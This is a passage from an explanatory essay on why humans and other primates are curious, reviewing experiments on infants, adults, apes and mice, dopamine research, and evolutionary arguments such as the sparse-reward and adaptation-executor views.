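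Boredom doesn't explain why the same person would take a risk to learn how one trick works but not another. Usefulness is also a poor explanation, although the knowledge might impress a friend. A habit formed by earlier rewards is harder to rule out, because the participants were mostly students of about twenty who had spent years earning praise and marks for knowing the answers.

### Toys that break the rules

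Infants have had less time to form such habits. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, showed 11-month-olds a toy that rolled down a ramp and behind a screen, towards a wall. When the experimenter removed the screen, the toy was either resting against the wall or on the far side, as if it had passed through. Other infants saw a toy slide along a surface and either stay on it or continue past the edge without falling. Each infant then had a minute to play with the toy it had watched and a new one.

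The 20 infants who had seen a toy do something impossible preferred it to a new toy, while the 20 who had seen an ordinary event showed no clear preference. A simple taste for novelty would favour the new toy, so something about the surprising event must have made the old one more attractive. The infants also tended to bang the toy that had passed through a wall and to drop the one that had floated.

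In another experiment, Stahl and Feigenson moved the toy up and down while playing a sound, such as a squeak. Infants learned to connect the sound with the toy only if the toy had just behaved impossibly. They didn't learn the connection when the experimenters switched to a different toy after an impossible event. Surprise therefore seems to have directed their learning towards the toy that behaved impossibly, rather than just exciting them.

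The infants might have banged the toy only to make the strange event happen again. Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, tested whether infants wanted an explanation. They repeated the experiment and again found that infants explored a toy more after it seemed to pass through the wall. Then they showed other infants the same event, followed by a large hole in the wall. These infants no longer preferred the toy, and the longer they had looked at the hole, the more they ignored the toy. If the surprise had only excited them, seeing the hole shouldn't have made this difference.

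Stahl and Feigenson tested only ten infants on each version of each event, and the tendency to drop the floating toy fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* says that developmental psychologists still disagree about whether visual features alone might explain why infants look longer at some impossible events. This is less of a problem for the experiments with the hole. However, 11-month-olds have also had time to learn that playing with a surprising toy makes a parent smile, so they may be exploring for that reward.

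### Fifty pictures that lead nowhere

The infants preferred a surprising toy to a novel one. To find out what drives exploration in adults, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, designed a world where a taste for novelty, surprise or information gain would lead to different behaviour. Each place in it was a picture on a screen with three disks below, and clicking a disk led to another picture. There were 61 pictures:

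| Part of the world | Pictures | Where the three disks lead |
|---|---|---|
| Path to the goal | 6 | One step forward, into a trap, or back to the same picture |
| Traps | 2 | Two disks stay in the traps, and one leads to the start of the path |
| Random part | 50 | Two disks lead to another random picture here, and one leads back to the path |
| Goals | 3 | The round ends |

People entered the random part from the fourth picture on the path, where one disk led to any of the 50 pictures instead of back to the same one. Modirshanechi and colleagues assigned this role to whichever disk a person clicked first there, so everybody visited the random part at least once.

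People had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but they didn't know how many other pictures there were or how these were connected. In practice they could reach only one goal, because the last step led to one of the other two about once in a hundred million times. The goal they could reach was worth 2 francs for 21 of the 57 people in the analysis, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17.

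The path is a sparse-reward problem, and the random part is a kind of noisy television. As with the child's flickering toy, someone who liked information gain would eventually lose interest in the random part, while someone who liked surprise would keep going back to it, and so would someone who liked novelty, because each of the 50 pictures came up so rarely.

During the first round, people learned to avoid the traps, and the random part's share of their clicks rose by about 14 percentage points from the first half of the round to the second. In later rounds, those with the 2-franc goal searched longest before going back to it, and their searches didn't get shorter from one round to the next. Some people with the 4-franc goal also kept visiting the random part, although they had already found the best prize.

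At the end of the experiment, Modirshanechi and colleagues asked people to draw the connections between some of the pictures. Of the 57 people, 30 correctly drew the whole route from the traps to the last picture before the goal, so they weren't simply lost.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared four models of how people chose. Three learned separate estimates of the money and the intrinsic reward to expect from each disk, and used both to choose. The intrinsic reward was novelty in one model, surprise in another and information gain in the third. The fourth had no intrinsic reward and explored only because its initial estimates of the money were high. The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the people and tested it on the rest.

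Novelty best explained most people's behaviour, and information gain came second. The novelty model predicted more than 40 per cent of clicks in the first round and more than 60 per cent in the fifth, compared with 33 per cent by guessing. It also most closely matched 43 summary measures of behaviour, including the time people spent in the random part.

Seeking novelty was a poor strategy in this world because none of the 50 random pictures led directly to a goal, but people couldn't know this. On average, a person would have seen about 32 of the pictures after 50 random moves, and would need about 225 moves to see them all. Someone who had found only 2 francs and knew that better goals existed had good reason to look among unfamiliar pictures. Modirshanechi and colleagues agree that it made sense for these people to keep searching, but think people spent too long in the random part.

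The people with the 4-franc goal are a better test of curiosity because they couldn't earn more by exploring. However, exploring took them only time, and going through the same few pictures five times is dull, so some of them may just have wanted a change. Modirshanechi and colleagues also excluded four people who took more than three times their group's average number of actions, because they saw this as a sign of inattention. Three of the four had the 4-franc goal, and they may have been the most curious people in that group.

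Modirshanechi and colleagues present the models with an intrinsic reward, which have 27 adjustable parameters, as a way to summarise behaviour, not as a proven account of what people were thinking. Their result is still a surprise, because many researchers had assumed that noisy televisions don't hold people's attention. Static soon looks all the same, whereas the random part of the experiment was more like changing channels. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare it to scrolling through new videos on social media.

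*Curiosity-driven exploration*, an earlier review by Modirshanechi and colleagues, reports that novelty best explains what people do in some experiments, while information gain or learning progress does so in others. We would expect this if people find more than one of these rewarding, like the mixed-reward agents that did well in Gruaz and colleagues' mazes. The review also supports the claim that exploring is useful when rewards are rare. When a reward took many steps to reach, people found it up to a hundred times faster than artificial agents that searched at random.

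### Information and the brain's reward system

If information is a reward, it should affect some of the same parts of the brain as food does. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe evidence that dopamine neurons, which respond to unexpected food and to signs that food is coming, also respond to new things and to signs that information is coming. But only some dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to novelty, while nearly all respond to unexpected rewards. There is also little direct evidence that surprise alone activates them. In one experiment, mice turned their attention to rare smells, but their dopamine neurons didn't respond.

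Bromberg-Martin and colleagues recorded from the lateral habenula, an evolutionarily old structure that influences dopamine neurons, while two of their monkeys chose between gambles. Many neurons there tracked the total value of a gamble, combining the value of the information with that of the juice. Passing a weak electric current through the habenula changed the monkeys' choices as if it had made the gamble on offer less valuable, which suggests that the habenula helps to produce the choice.

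Lau and colleagues scanned the brains of 61 people as they decided whether to risk a shock to satisfy their curiosity or to get food. About half were shown magic tricks, and the rest trivia questions. Part of the striatum, a region that receives signals from dopamine neurons, was more active when people saw a trick, question or food for which they would later accept the gamble. A larger part of the striatum was more active when they made the decision. The pattern was much the same for curiosity and food. These are correlations, and Lau and colleagues note that the striatum does more than process reward.

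Evidence from mice suggests that dopamine affects novelty-seeking. Shan, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Reduction in the activity of VTA/SNc dopaminergic neurons underlies aging-related decline*, found that old mice explored new objects and unfamiliar mice less than young ones did. The old mice's dopamine neurons also fired less often. In one midbrain area, 7 of 27 neurons recorded from old mice were silent, compared with 1 of 20 from young mice. Shan and colleagues conclude from further tests that the reduced firing causes the decline in exploration.

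The young mice explored a new object eagerly in the first minute, but they avoided it in the second before coming back in the third. Modirshanechi and colleagues' review links dopamine release in one part of the striatum to the avoidance of new objects. So more dopamine activity in response to something new doesn't necessarily mean that the animal likes it.

Other studies suggest that this response may help memory. *Broad brain networks support curiosity-motivated incidental learning of naturalistic dynamic stimuli* describes evidence that people remember an answer better if they were curious about the question. They also better remember unrelated things they saw while waiting for the answer. This seems to involve activity in the midbrain, the striatum and the hippocampus, which is important for memory.

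This evidence supports the idea that information is a reward, but it does little to show whether the reward is primary or learned. Dopamine neurons respond to learned signs of food, and the prospect of money activates the striatum, although nobody is born wanting money. Hull could have accepted most of these findings. He would have had more trouble explaining neurons in the monkey's parietal cortex that respond to expected information regardless of how much reward is coming. If information were rewarding only because it had led to food or juice, we might expect these responses to vary with the size of the reward.

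### A lifelong habit or an inherited taste?

A common objection to experiments like these is that information is usually useful outside the laboratory. This could mean that the animal expects to use the particular information it is seeking. That is unlikely for Bromberg-Martin and colleagues' monkeys, which had extensive training in a task where the information never helped. Alternatively, an animal may have learned earlier in life that information tends to be useful, and kept the habit of seeking it. It may also have inherited a taste for information because information tended to help its ancestors. Kidd and Hayden raise this last possibility for the monkey that works for a chance to look around. An inherited taste of this kind is what the evolutionary explanation of curiosity proposes, so it isn't a rival explanation.

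Researchers would need animals for which exploring had never led to food, safety or company to separate a habit from an inherited taste. Studying the very young is the closest they can easily get, so the early start of exploration is still the best evidence against Hull. The modern studies used adults and 11-month-olds, so they show more about how much people and monkeys value information than about why they value it.

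Even if a taste for novelty is inherited, the rarity of food and mates may not be why selection favoured it. None of these studies measured how many offspring curious individuals had, or compared populations that needed many steps to get food with populations that didn't. The taste could also be a side effect of a learning system that evolved for finding food and that treats anything unknown as possibly good.

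People and monkeys in these experiments also gave up only a cent, a drop of juice or some time, or risked only an unpleasant shock, whereas an ancestral animal that explored risked a fatal snakebite. Laboratory rats and mice come from many generations bred in captivity, where boldness carried little risk, so their willingness to explore may differ from that of their wild ancestors.

In a review, Modirshanechi and colleagues call evolutionary models of curiosity "conceptual theories" and find it hard to see what predictions existing methods could definitively test. A less direct approach is to compare species. If rare rewards favoured curiosity, animals that need many learned steps to reach their food should tend to be more curious than animals that graze.

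## Are humans unusually curious, and why would they be?

Apes are a useful first comparison because they are our closest living relatives. Much of their food takes skill to get, so the sparse-reward argument predicts that they should explore a great deal. *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects* (Laumer, Kansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a rough order in which lemurs and their relatives explore objects least, monkeys explore them more, and great apes more still. Humans handle objects in the most varied ways of all. But wild apes mostly keep their distance from new things.

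### A log full of honey

Schuppli, Nellissen and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans' curiosity*, tested orangutans at Suaq Balimbing in Sumatra. They filled a hole in a log with forest honey, fixed honeycombs to the outside, and hung the log in the trees 5 to 20 metres from an animal that was resting or feeding. They used natural materials because wild orangutans hardly ever approach foreign materials. In 170 trials with 23 animals, the orangutans looked at the log 68 per cent of the time and approached it 64 per cent of the time, but touched it in only 14 trials (8 per cent). They used a tool to touch it in 43 per cent of those 14 trials.

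| | Young (3–14 years) | Mothers | Adult males without cheek pads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time looking at the log | 233 seconds | 103 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Average time before approaching | 3.4 minutes | 8.6 minutes | 19.9 minutes |
| Animals that ever touched it | 4 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 8 |

Most of these animals did not take a familiar food hanging in front of them, which is good evidence of caution. The experiment is a poorer measure of curiosity, because an orangutan that approached may just have wanted honey. A hint of this is that when fewer trees were in fruit, the orangutans approached the log sooner but spent less time looking at it.

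The young orangutans were the most interested and also showed more signs of alarm, such as scratching and distress calls, than the adult males did. Biologists call attraction to new things neophilia and avoidance of them neophobia, and a single animal can show both towards the same object. The young may have been more nervous by nature, or going closer may have alarmed them.

Orangutans also looked longer and came closer when a companion was approaching the log. They touched the log in 11 of the 93 trials with such a companion (12 per cent) and in 3 of the other 77 (4 per cent), though a difference of this size could be due to chance. Some may have come closer only to stay near the companion, as a young orangutan would with its mother.

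Wild African apes reacted somewhat differently to automatic cameras in the forest. *Novelty Response of Wild African Apes to Camera traps* reports that, across 43 groups at 14 sites, bonobos and gorillas were more inclined to look at the cameras than chimpanzees were. Young apes again looked longest, but apes with fewer companions nearby also looked longer. Schuppli and colleagues suggest that companions' behaviour towards the object matters, rather than their number, and the African study didn't take that behaviour into account.

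### What changes in a zoo

For *Contrasting responses to novelty by wild and captive orangutans*, Forss, Schuppli and colleagues (2015) put new objects on platforms in the canopy and filmed any visitors. Wild orangutans in Borneo and Sumatra gradually came closer as the objects became familiar, but they avoided touching them during many encounters over several months. Orangutans in two zoos approached the same objects immediately.

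Zoo orangutans also explore familiar objects more than wild ones do, so fear of new things can't be the whole difference. Laumer and colleagues recorded about 12,000 occasions when wild orangutans at Suaq or orangutans in four German and Swiss zoos handled and inspected something, not counting feeding and nest-building. Almost all the objects were familiar to the animals. The zoo orangutans explored more often and used 123 kinds of exploratory action, compared with 63 in the wild. They also did more with bark, leaves and other natural objects that both groups had. But a bout of exploration typically lasted about 30 seconds in both settings.

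Wild orangutans explored most at two to three years of age and hardly at all by around eight, when young orangutans at Suaq stop suckling. Zoo orangutans stop suckling earlier, but they were still exploring a great deal at eight. Laumer and colleagues take this as evidence that wild orangutans explore less once they have to find all their own food. Wild orangutans also need their hands to hold on to branches, whereas zoo orangutans spend more time on the ground.

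Researchers have found similar differences in other species. *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys* describes captive hyenas as less fearful of new things and more exploratory than wild ones. The usual explanations are that captive animals have spare time and energy and don't need to watch for predators. Forss and colleagues add that apes look to others to learn whether a new thing is safe, and that zoo apes can also look to their keepers. In line with this, *Orientation toward humans predicts cognitive performance in orang-utans* links captive orangutans' interest in people to how much they explore and how well they solve problems.

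Wild orangutans have good reasons for caution. Schuppli and colleagues point out that an exploring animal loses time, is less watchful, and risks injury, poisoning or attack. Suppose an unfamiliar fruit has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a useful food, which would raise an orangutan's expected number of young by 5 per cent, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the orangutan before it has bred. The average gain from trying the fruit is then 0.05 per cent and the average loss is 0.1 per cent, so the orangutan should leave it alone. If it has seen another orangutan eat the fruit without harm, so that the risk of death is only 1 in 10,000, the average loss falls to 0.01 per cent and the fruit is worth trying.

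Wild and zoo orangutans belong to the same species, so selection can't have fixed how much orangutans explore. The evolutionary argument has to explain why selection seems to have given them an appetite for exploring that depends on safety, food and company. In the equation for the monkey in the fruit tree, living in a zoo might raise β, the weight on novelty, or it might only remove deterrents to exploring that the equation leaves out. We can't tell which from behaviour alone.

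Wild adults rarely show curiosity, but wild infants do, while their mothers feed them, protect them and show them what is safe to eat. This may help explain why selection maintains the trait. Zoos provide much the same conditions for adults.

### Apes and children compared

Pelz and Kidd (2020), in *The elaboration of exploratory play*, say that humans explore more than other species and will give up more for the opportunity. Many comparisons behind such claims are unfair to the apes. A child in a modern city is safe, well fed and surrounded by objects adults have made for her to handle, so in these respects her life is more like a zoo orangutan's than a wild one's. *The curious case of great ape curiosity* (2022) makes the related point that our ancestors lived with dangers that would not necessarily have favoured curiosity in an individual.

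A fairer comparison is between children and captive apes. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2023), in *Comparative curiosity*, gave 21 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans at a research centre in Leipzig a choice between a see-through cup with one grape under it and an opaque cup with two. An ape got whatever was under the cup it chose and didn't find out what was under the other. In the first 16 trials, apes chose the opaque cup 16 per cent of the time, and 16 of the 21 never chose it. In a similar experiment with stickers, 52 children aged three or five chose the opaque cup 41 per cent of the time.

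The apes could have gained by being more curious. Suppose an ape expected 16 trials and thought the opaque cup either always held two grapes or was always empty. If it tried the cup once and found two grapes, it could stay with that cup and collect 32 in all. If it found nothing, it could collect 15 from the other cup, one fewer than if it had never tried the opaque one. Trying the opaque cup would therefore be worthwhile if the chance that it held grapes was more than about 6 per cent. However, the apes didn't know how many trials there would be.

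After the experimenter showed them that a different opaque cup held more grapes, the apes chose the original opaque cup 68 per cent of the time. So they could use information about hidden food once they had it, but few took a risk to get that information. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano think the apes were less motivated to explore the unknown, though they allow that the apes may just have been more averse to risk. A grape may also matter more to an ape than a sticker does to a child, and a child who picks the opaque cup may be hoping for more stickers rather than satisfying her curiosity. Still, children who had found the better cup went back to the see-through one in 47 per cent of later trials, so collecting as many stickers as possible can't have been their only aim.

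Apes and children are more alike in their interest in others. In *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions*, Lewis, Ritov and colleagues (2025) gave 27 chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary a minute with two boxes, each containing a tablet that played a video. One video showed two familiar chimpanzees playing, grooming, fighting or caring for one another. The other showed similar footage with one of the animals edited out. The chimpanzees watched the pairs for 7.0 seconds on average and the single animals for 4.2. Thirty children aged four to six, given half a minute with similar videos of children, watched the pairs for 14.0 seconds and the single children for 9.7.

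The researchers then tested whether chimpanzees would give up food to watch. For 16 of them, one box now released one or two jackfruit seeds every 15 seconds, while the other held a tablet that was either blank or playing scenes of chimpanzees fighting. They spent 40 seconds of the minute away from the food when the video was on and 35 when the tablet was blank. Males looked into the tablet box for 7.6 seconds when the video was on and 1.7 when the tablet was blank, while females looked for 2.3 and 3.1 seconds. Since the chimpanzees spent most of their time away from the food doing something other than watching, that time is a poor measure of how much food they would give up to watch. The videos also had sound, which alone may have attracted the males.

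The children chose between marbles and a video. Four-year-olds stayed away from the marbles longer when the video showed two children instead of one, but five- and six-year-olds did the opposite. Lewis and colleagues have no clear explanation for this difference. In a third experiment, chimpanzees were about equally interested in friendly and hostile scenes. Boys watched more of the hostile scenes as they got older, while girls tended to watch more of the friendly ones.

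These experiments suggest that humans and chimpanzees are both interested in social life, but they can't show which species is more interested. The chimpanzees were adults aged 17 to 40. The children were more used to screens, and an experimenter had told them they could open either box. A scene with two individuals also contains more information than a scene with one, so the result may reflect a general interest in information.

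People and other primates may also differ little in how much they will give up for information. In Bromberg-Martin and colleagues' gambles, people and one of the monkeys gave up similar shares of a typical reward for information they couldn't use. Humans probably do explore more than other apes when both are safe and well fed, but the best direct evidence for this comes from a few dozen apes and children choosing between cups.

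### A childhood in which others provide the food

Gopnik (2020) argues in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* that humans evolved a long, protected childhood that gives them time to explore widely before they have to concentrate on getting things done. She finds that novelty-seeking and play also come early in life in other animals. Fröhlich, Boeckx and Tennie (2025) propose in *The role of exploration and exploitation in primate communication* that young apes similarly try out many gestures and calls and later settle on the ones that work, somewhat as human infants do in learning language.

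A child gives up less food than an adult does by spending an hour exploring instead of working. Suppose a small child would dig up 0.2 kilograms of tubers an hour, a tenth of what a Hadza woman does, and that an hour spent exploring would raise either one's yield by one gram an hour for the rest of her life. The child would make up for the lost food after 200 hours of digging, and the woman after 2,000. The child also has more years in which to benefit, and she won't go hungry in the meantime if other people feed her.

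This fits the fact that wild orangutans stop exploring at about the age when their mothers stop feeding them. But a long infancy isn't enough to set humans apart, since orangutans at Suaq suckle until they are about eight, far longer than most human children. Human children differ in that other people keep feeding them for years after weaning. If being fed makes exploration worthwhile, we would expect human children to keep exploring at ages when wild orangutans have almost stopped.

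Pelz and Kidd's experiment supports this. They gave 105 American children, aged 22 months to 12 years, a tablet game with monsters to feed, eight foods and various ways to cook and season them. The game awarded no points and set no goals. Pelz and Kidd recorded every touch in the first five minutes. To measure how varied a child's play was, they compressed the list of things the child had touched, much as a computer compresses a file. A list with repeated patterns shrinks more than a varied one of the same length.

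Older children discovered more new objects per touch and played less repetitively. Pelz and Kidd conclude that exploration becomes broader and more efficient throughout childhood, contrary to the idea that it declines from infancy onwards. However, age explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in discoveries per touch and 14 per cent of the variation in how complex play was. Younger children may also have repeated actions because they remembered less of what they had done, rather than because they were less curious. Nothing in the game could hurt anyone, so the results are weak evidence of how children of different ages would treat an unknown fruit.

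Other experiments do find that children explore more than adults. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano describe one by Schulz and colleagues, in which children aged 7 to 11 sought out uncertain options more than adults did but collected fewer rewards. This needn't conflict with Pelz and Kidd's results, because people can explore less often as they age and still get better at it. Pelz and Kidd also report that surveys of adults usually find modest declines in curiosity with age, but these surveys ask people how curious they feel, which may not match how much they explore.

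The timing therefore fits a modified version of Gopnik's argument. Human exploration doesn't end at weaning, and it appears to decline gradually in adulthood. We would expect this if people still had things to learn and time to use what they learned. But the children in these studies didn't have to feed themselves, and few adults in rich countries forage. A better test would follow children in foraging societies to see whether they explore less as they supply more of their own food.

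### Skills that take decades

Human childhood may be so long because there is so much to learn. In *A theory of human life history evolution*, Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000) argue that humans' reliance on rich but hard-to-get foods, such as game, buried roots and nuts, favoured large brains, long lives and a long period of learning during which older people feed the young. In *The life history of human foraging*, Koster, McElreath and colleagues (2020) tested part of this argument using about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people at 40 locations. They estimate that hunting skill peaks, on average, between ages 30 and 35.

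If a boy of ten starts to learn skills that will make him a good hunter at thirty, most of the benefit is 20 years away. A learner that discounted the future by only 1 per cent a day would give almost no weight to a meal that distant. So the boy needs a more immediate reason to handle arrows and study tracks, and enjoying it would be one. This is an unusually clear case of the sparse-reward argument, and it would apply more to humans than to an animal that feeds itself competently by the age of two.

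A young hunter may have reasons other than curiosity to keep learning. He can catch small animals in the meantime, and adults may praise him. Much of his improvement may come from practice, and practising a shot for the thousandth time isn't exploring. Slow learning shows that humans needed some motive to keep at a task for years, but that motive could be curiosity, persistence or a desire for esteem.

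Our ancestors' habitats may also have made them more curious. Schuppli and colleagues note that new objects are rare in undisturbed forest, so curiosity about them would seldom help a wild orangutan. People who moved into deserts, grasslands and the Arctic kept meeting unfamiliar plants and animals, and in an empty region they had no neighbours to copy. Finding exploration rewarding would have helped them, as long as what they learned in each place stayed useful. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano mention a hypothesis that high curiosity helped people to spread out of Africa. People could also have become more curious because they kept moving, and hunger, climate or conflict could have made them move in the first place.

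### Does copying replace exploring?

Humans learn a great deal from one another, which ought to reduce the need to explore. Even orangutans, which spend much of their time alone, rely heavily on social learning. The Max Planck Society's *Orangutans can't master their complex diets without cultural knowledge* describes a simulation of how wild orangutans develop their diets. Simulated orangutans that couldn't watch others closely learned only 85 per cent of the full adult diet by adulthood. Those that also couldn't spend time near others had far narrower diets and stopped adding to them well before they were grown.

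*The reluctant innovator* (2016) reports that young wild orangutans avoid exploring independently and acquire nearly all their skills through exploration that others prompt. This is awkward for the sparse-reward argument, because we might have expected animals with such a complex diet to explore widely by themselves. Young orangutans still handle and test things, but mostly things that have already attracted another orangutan's attention, so social learning guides their exploration and only partly replaces it.

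Copying can also make exploring more productive. Suppose an animal's neighbours know the ten-step route to food, and a better food lies two steps further on. If the animal chose at random among four actions at every step, it would need 4¹² attempts on average, or nearly 17 million, to reach the better food. If it copied the first ten steps and chose at random only for the last two, it would need 16. An animal that tested untried actions would need at most 37 attempts alone, and at most 7 if it copied the first ten steps. But copying also makes a special taste for exploring less necessary, since 16 random attempts is not many.

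Another difficulty is that copiers can take advantage of explorers. Suppose finding a new food takes 3 units of effort and the food is then worth 10 units to everyone in the group. The explorer gains 7 and everyone who copies gains 10. If nobody explores, nobody gains anything. A taste for exploring would spread while explorers were rare and discoveries few, but would stop once there were enough explorers to copy. If the explorer also got 4 units' worth of extra food or esteem, it would gain 11 and do better than the copiers. So whether culture favours curious individuals depends partly on how much of a discovery's value the discoverer can keep.

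Even in humans, being curious is not the same as being inventive. In one well-known task, a child has to make a hook to lift a small bucket out of a tube. Scientific American's *Where Creativity Comes From* reports that most five-year-olds and about half of eight-year-olds fail, and that children of South African Bushmen find the task just as hard. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans* (Laumer, Call and colleagues, 2018) reports that some of the five captive orangutans given a version of the task made a hook without a demonstration. Inverse describes a 2014 experiment in which only 12.4 per cent of children found a new way to solve a puzzle, while the rest kept to methods they had already seen, even inefficient ones.

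If children are no better than apes at inventing tools, humans may owe their technology less to individual curiosity than to how well they preserve and combine discoveries. *The origins of human cumulative culture* credits the social life of foragers, who share food, live with unrelated people and move often between camps. Knowledge can then build up across many people without any one of them having to know or discover much of it. This explanation requires people to do some exploring, but not to be exceptionally curious.

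*Teaching and curiosity* (van Schaik, Pradhan and Tennie, 2019) gives curiosity a larger role and proposes that curiosity and teaching drove cumulative culture at successive stages of human evolution. Culture would also have changed the conditions for curiosity, because weapons, fire and company make exploring safer, and a camp full of tools gives a child more to find out about than a forest does. Caroline Schuppli, quoted in the Max Planck Society's *Curious kids*, thinks that learning and innovation may not have been solitary activities in our early history. Even orangutans, the least social of the great apes, are more curious in company.

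On this view, human curiosity could have developed from the flexible appetite for exploration that apes already had. Once people had made their surroundings safer and fed their children for longer, that appetite would have led them to explore much more without any genetic change, as it does in zoo orangutans. Selection could then have strengthened the appetite, but the evidence from apes doesn't show that this happened.

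### A gene for going further?

Some researchers have looked for signs of such selection in DRD4, a gene for one of the brain's dopamine receptors. One stretch of the gene repeats between two and eleven times, depending on the version. The version with four repeats is the most common worldwide. The version with seven, called 7R, makes a receptor that responds more weakly to dopamine, and some studies have linked it to novelty-seeking. Researchers have proposed that 7R makes people seek novelty, that novelty-seekers were more likely to migrate or did better in new places, and that 7R therefore became more common along migration routes.

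*The 7-Repeat (7R) Variant of the DRD4 Gene and Ways of Coping* puts the frequency of the 7R variant at 2 per cent in Asia and 48 per cent in the Americas. *A common copy-number variant within SIRPB1 correlates with human Out-of-Africa migration* summarises the original evidence for a link between DRD4 and migration. Populations that had migrated further between 30,000 and 1,000 years ago had more of the DRD4 versions linked to novelty-seeking, and nomadic populations had more of them than settled ones.

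Correlations like these can arise without selection. When a small group leaves to settle a new region, some gene variants will by chance be more common in it than in the population it left. Its descendants inherit those frequencies and carry them along as they migrate farther. Suppose 7R happened to be common among the first people to enter the Americas. Twenty peoples descended from them might then all have high frequencies of 7R and a history of long migrations, but this would be closer to one coincidence than to twenty independent pieces of evidence.

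Matthews and Butler (2011) tried to correct for shared ancestry by estimating how closely populations are related from other parts of the genome, which selection is unlikely to have affected. They still found an association between DRD4 and distance from Africa, so shared ancestry may not explain all of it. But the association can't show that novelty-seeking was the reason, because DRD4 could have affected something else that mattered during migration. The 7R variant is also very rare in East Asians, even though their ancestors travelled a long way from Africa too.

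DNA near the gene offers another test. If selection spreads a variant quickly, the stretches of DNA on either side of it spread too, before recombination can break them up. *The role of D4 receptor gene exon III polymorphisms* describes an early analysis in which researchers concluded that 7R began as a rare mutation and became common through selection. Later analyses with much more genetic data, including the one in *No Evidence for Strong Recent Positive Selection Favoring the 7 Repeat Allele*, found little evidence of such selection. Weak or very old selection would be harder to detect, so these analyses don't rule it out.

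The first step of the proposal is also doubtful, because studies conflict on whether 7R makes people seek novelty. Munafò and colleagues (2008) combined many studies and found no reliable association between the number of repeats and novelty-seeking. They did find an association with a different variant of DRD4, but estimated that it could account for at most 3 per cent of the differences between people. *The effect of the 7R allele at the DRD4 locus* (2023) reports that 7R affects how Senegalese fishermen respond to risk. However, somebody can enjoy a gamble without being curious, and the wild orangutans show that an animal can be curious and still avoid risks.

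Even if 7R made some people keener on new things, it couldn't explain why humans in general are curious. Most people don't carry it, and children in East Asia take toys apart just as children elsewhere do. Any inherited difference in curiosity between humans and other apes would have to come from genes that nearly all humans share.

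## Is curiosity an adaptation that people carry out even when it does not pay?

A retired engineer spends three years working out how a lost medieval clock kept time. Nobody pays him, and nothing he learns will help his grandchildren. If humans inherited a taste for exploring because it helped their ancestors, he can be explained as an adaptation executor, someone who acts on that taste whether or not it raises his fitness. But curiosity could also be only a side effect of having a brain that learns, and never have helped anyone. That would explain him just as well, so people's curiosity about useless things isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

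### Two gaps between fitness and what people want

What people want can differ from what increases their fitness for two reasons. First, the things they find innately rewarding may not increase their fitness. People can enjoy sweetness and novelty without knowing or caring how these affect the number of their descendants. Second, people learn to want things that are not innately rewarding. The engineer wasn't born with an interest in clocks, but he enjoys finding things out, and clocks gave him plenty to find out. Over time he came to want old manuals, a quiet workshop and money for brass.

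In reinforcement learning terms, the first gap is between fitness and the reward function, and the second is between the reward function and the value function. Selection can change what is innately rewarding only over generations, as people with some tastes leave more descendants than people with others. Experience can change what one person wants within days, but wants sometimes lag behind enjoyment, so a collector may keep buying manuals for years after he has stopped enjoying them.

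A gap between genetic fitness and what an organism finds rewarding can itself raise fitness. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, a bird ate far more worms when it found both eating and neglected actions rewarding than when it found only eating rewarding. The extra reward helped because the bird's ability to learn was limited.

Curiosity can benefit a person overall even when most acts of curiosity are useless. Suppose a woman comes across 100 unfamiliar things in her life. Looking into each one takes 1 unit of effort, and three of them turn out to be worth 50 units each, but she can't tell beforehand which ones. If she looks into all of them, she gains 150 units and uses 100. Ninety-seven of her investigations are a waste, yet she ends up 50 units ahead of somebody who ignores everything new. More generally, Cosmides and Tooby (1987), in *From Evolution to Behavior*, state that selection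 can favour a trait that often does harm, as long as its benefits, weighted by how often they occur, outweigh its disadvantages.

An innate reward is therefore an error only if the same learner, in the same surroundings, would have done better with another reward it could have had. A woman would do better still if she knew which three things were valuable, but that advantage would come from knowledge she doesn't have, not from a different taste.

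### Is curiosity too general to be an adaptation?

The executor view seems to fit the sparse-reward argument well, since in both, people pursue things other than fitness because doing so worked for their ancestors. But Cosmides and Tooby, who did much to develop the executor view, also argue that general-purpose mechanisms can't solve the problems that matter for survival and reproduction. A reward for exploring anything at all looks like a general-purpose mechanism.

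Their argument starts with a person whose only rule is to have as many grandchildren as possible. She must choose between eating fruit and faeces. She can't live two lives that differ only in her diet, so if she eats fruit and has six grandchildren, she still won't know whether faeces would have given her more. She could watch what other people eat, but their lives differ in many other ways, and she would have to wait two generations for the results. Copying them won't help unless they have already solved the problem. If a tiger bounds towards her, she has even less time and countless possible responses to consider, including singing and filing her toenails.

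Success also means different things for different problems. With a close relative, it means not mating with them, helping them when they are in need, and keeping away from them while carrying an infectious disease. No single signal could indicate a mistake in all three cases. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that at least some innate mechanisms must be specialised, with built-in knowledge about food, predators, relatives and so on.

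They also pointed to the artificial intelligence of the 1980s, when programs could learn by trial and error only if programmers had first described the subject in detail. General learning methods have since become far more capable, so that part of the case is outdated. But someone still has to decide what counts as success for a program, and this part of the argument matters most for animals.

Much of the argument supports curiosity. The rule about grandchildren fails because its measure of success comes too late and depends on too many other things, which is also the second premise of the sparse-reward argument. Novelty doesn't have this problem, because an animal can register immediately that it hasn't been somewhere before or that something it expected didn't happen.

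An animal can't judge from novelty alone whether a thing is good or bad for it. If it cared only about novelty, it would taste faeces as readily as fruit and be fascinated by tigers, so it also needs disgust, fear and hunger. Cosmides allowed for general mechanisms on roughly this condition. Lloyd (1999), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, quotes her as writing that such mechanisms couldn't have produced fit behaviour "unless they were embedded in a constellation of specialized, content-dependent mechanisms". Curiosity that gives way to fear and disgust would meet this condition, so the argument counts only against curiosity as an animal's sole or dominant drive.

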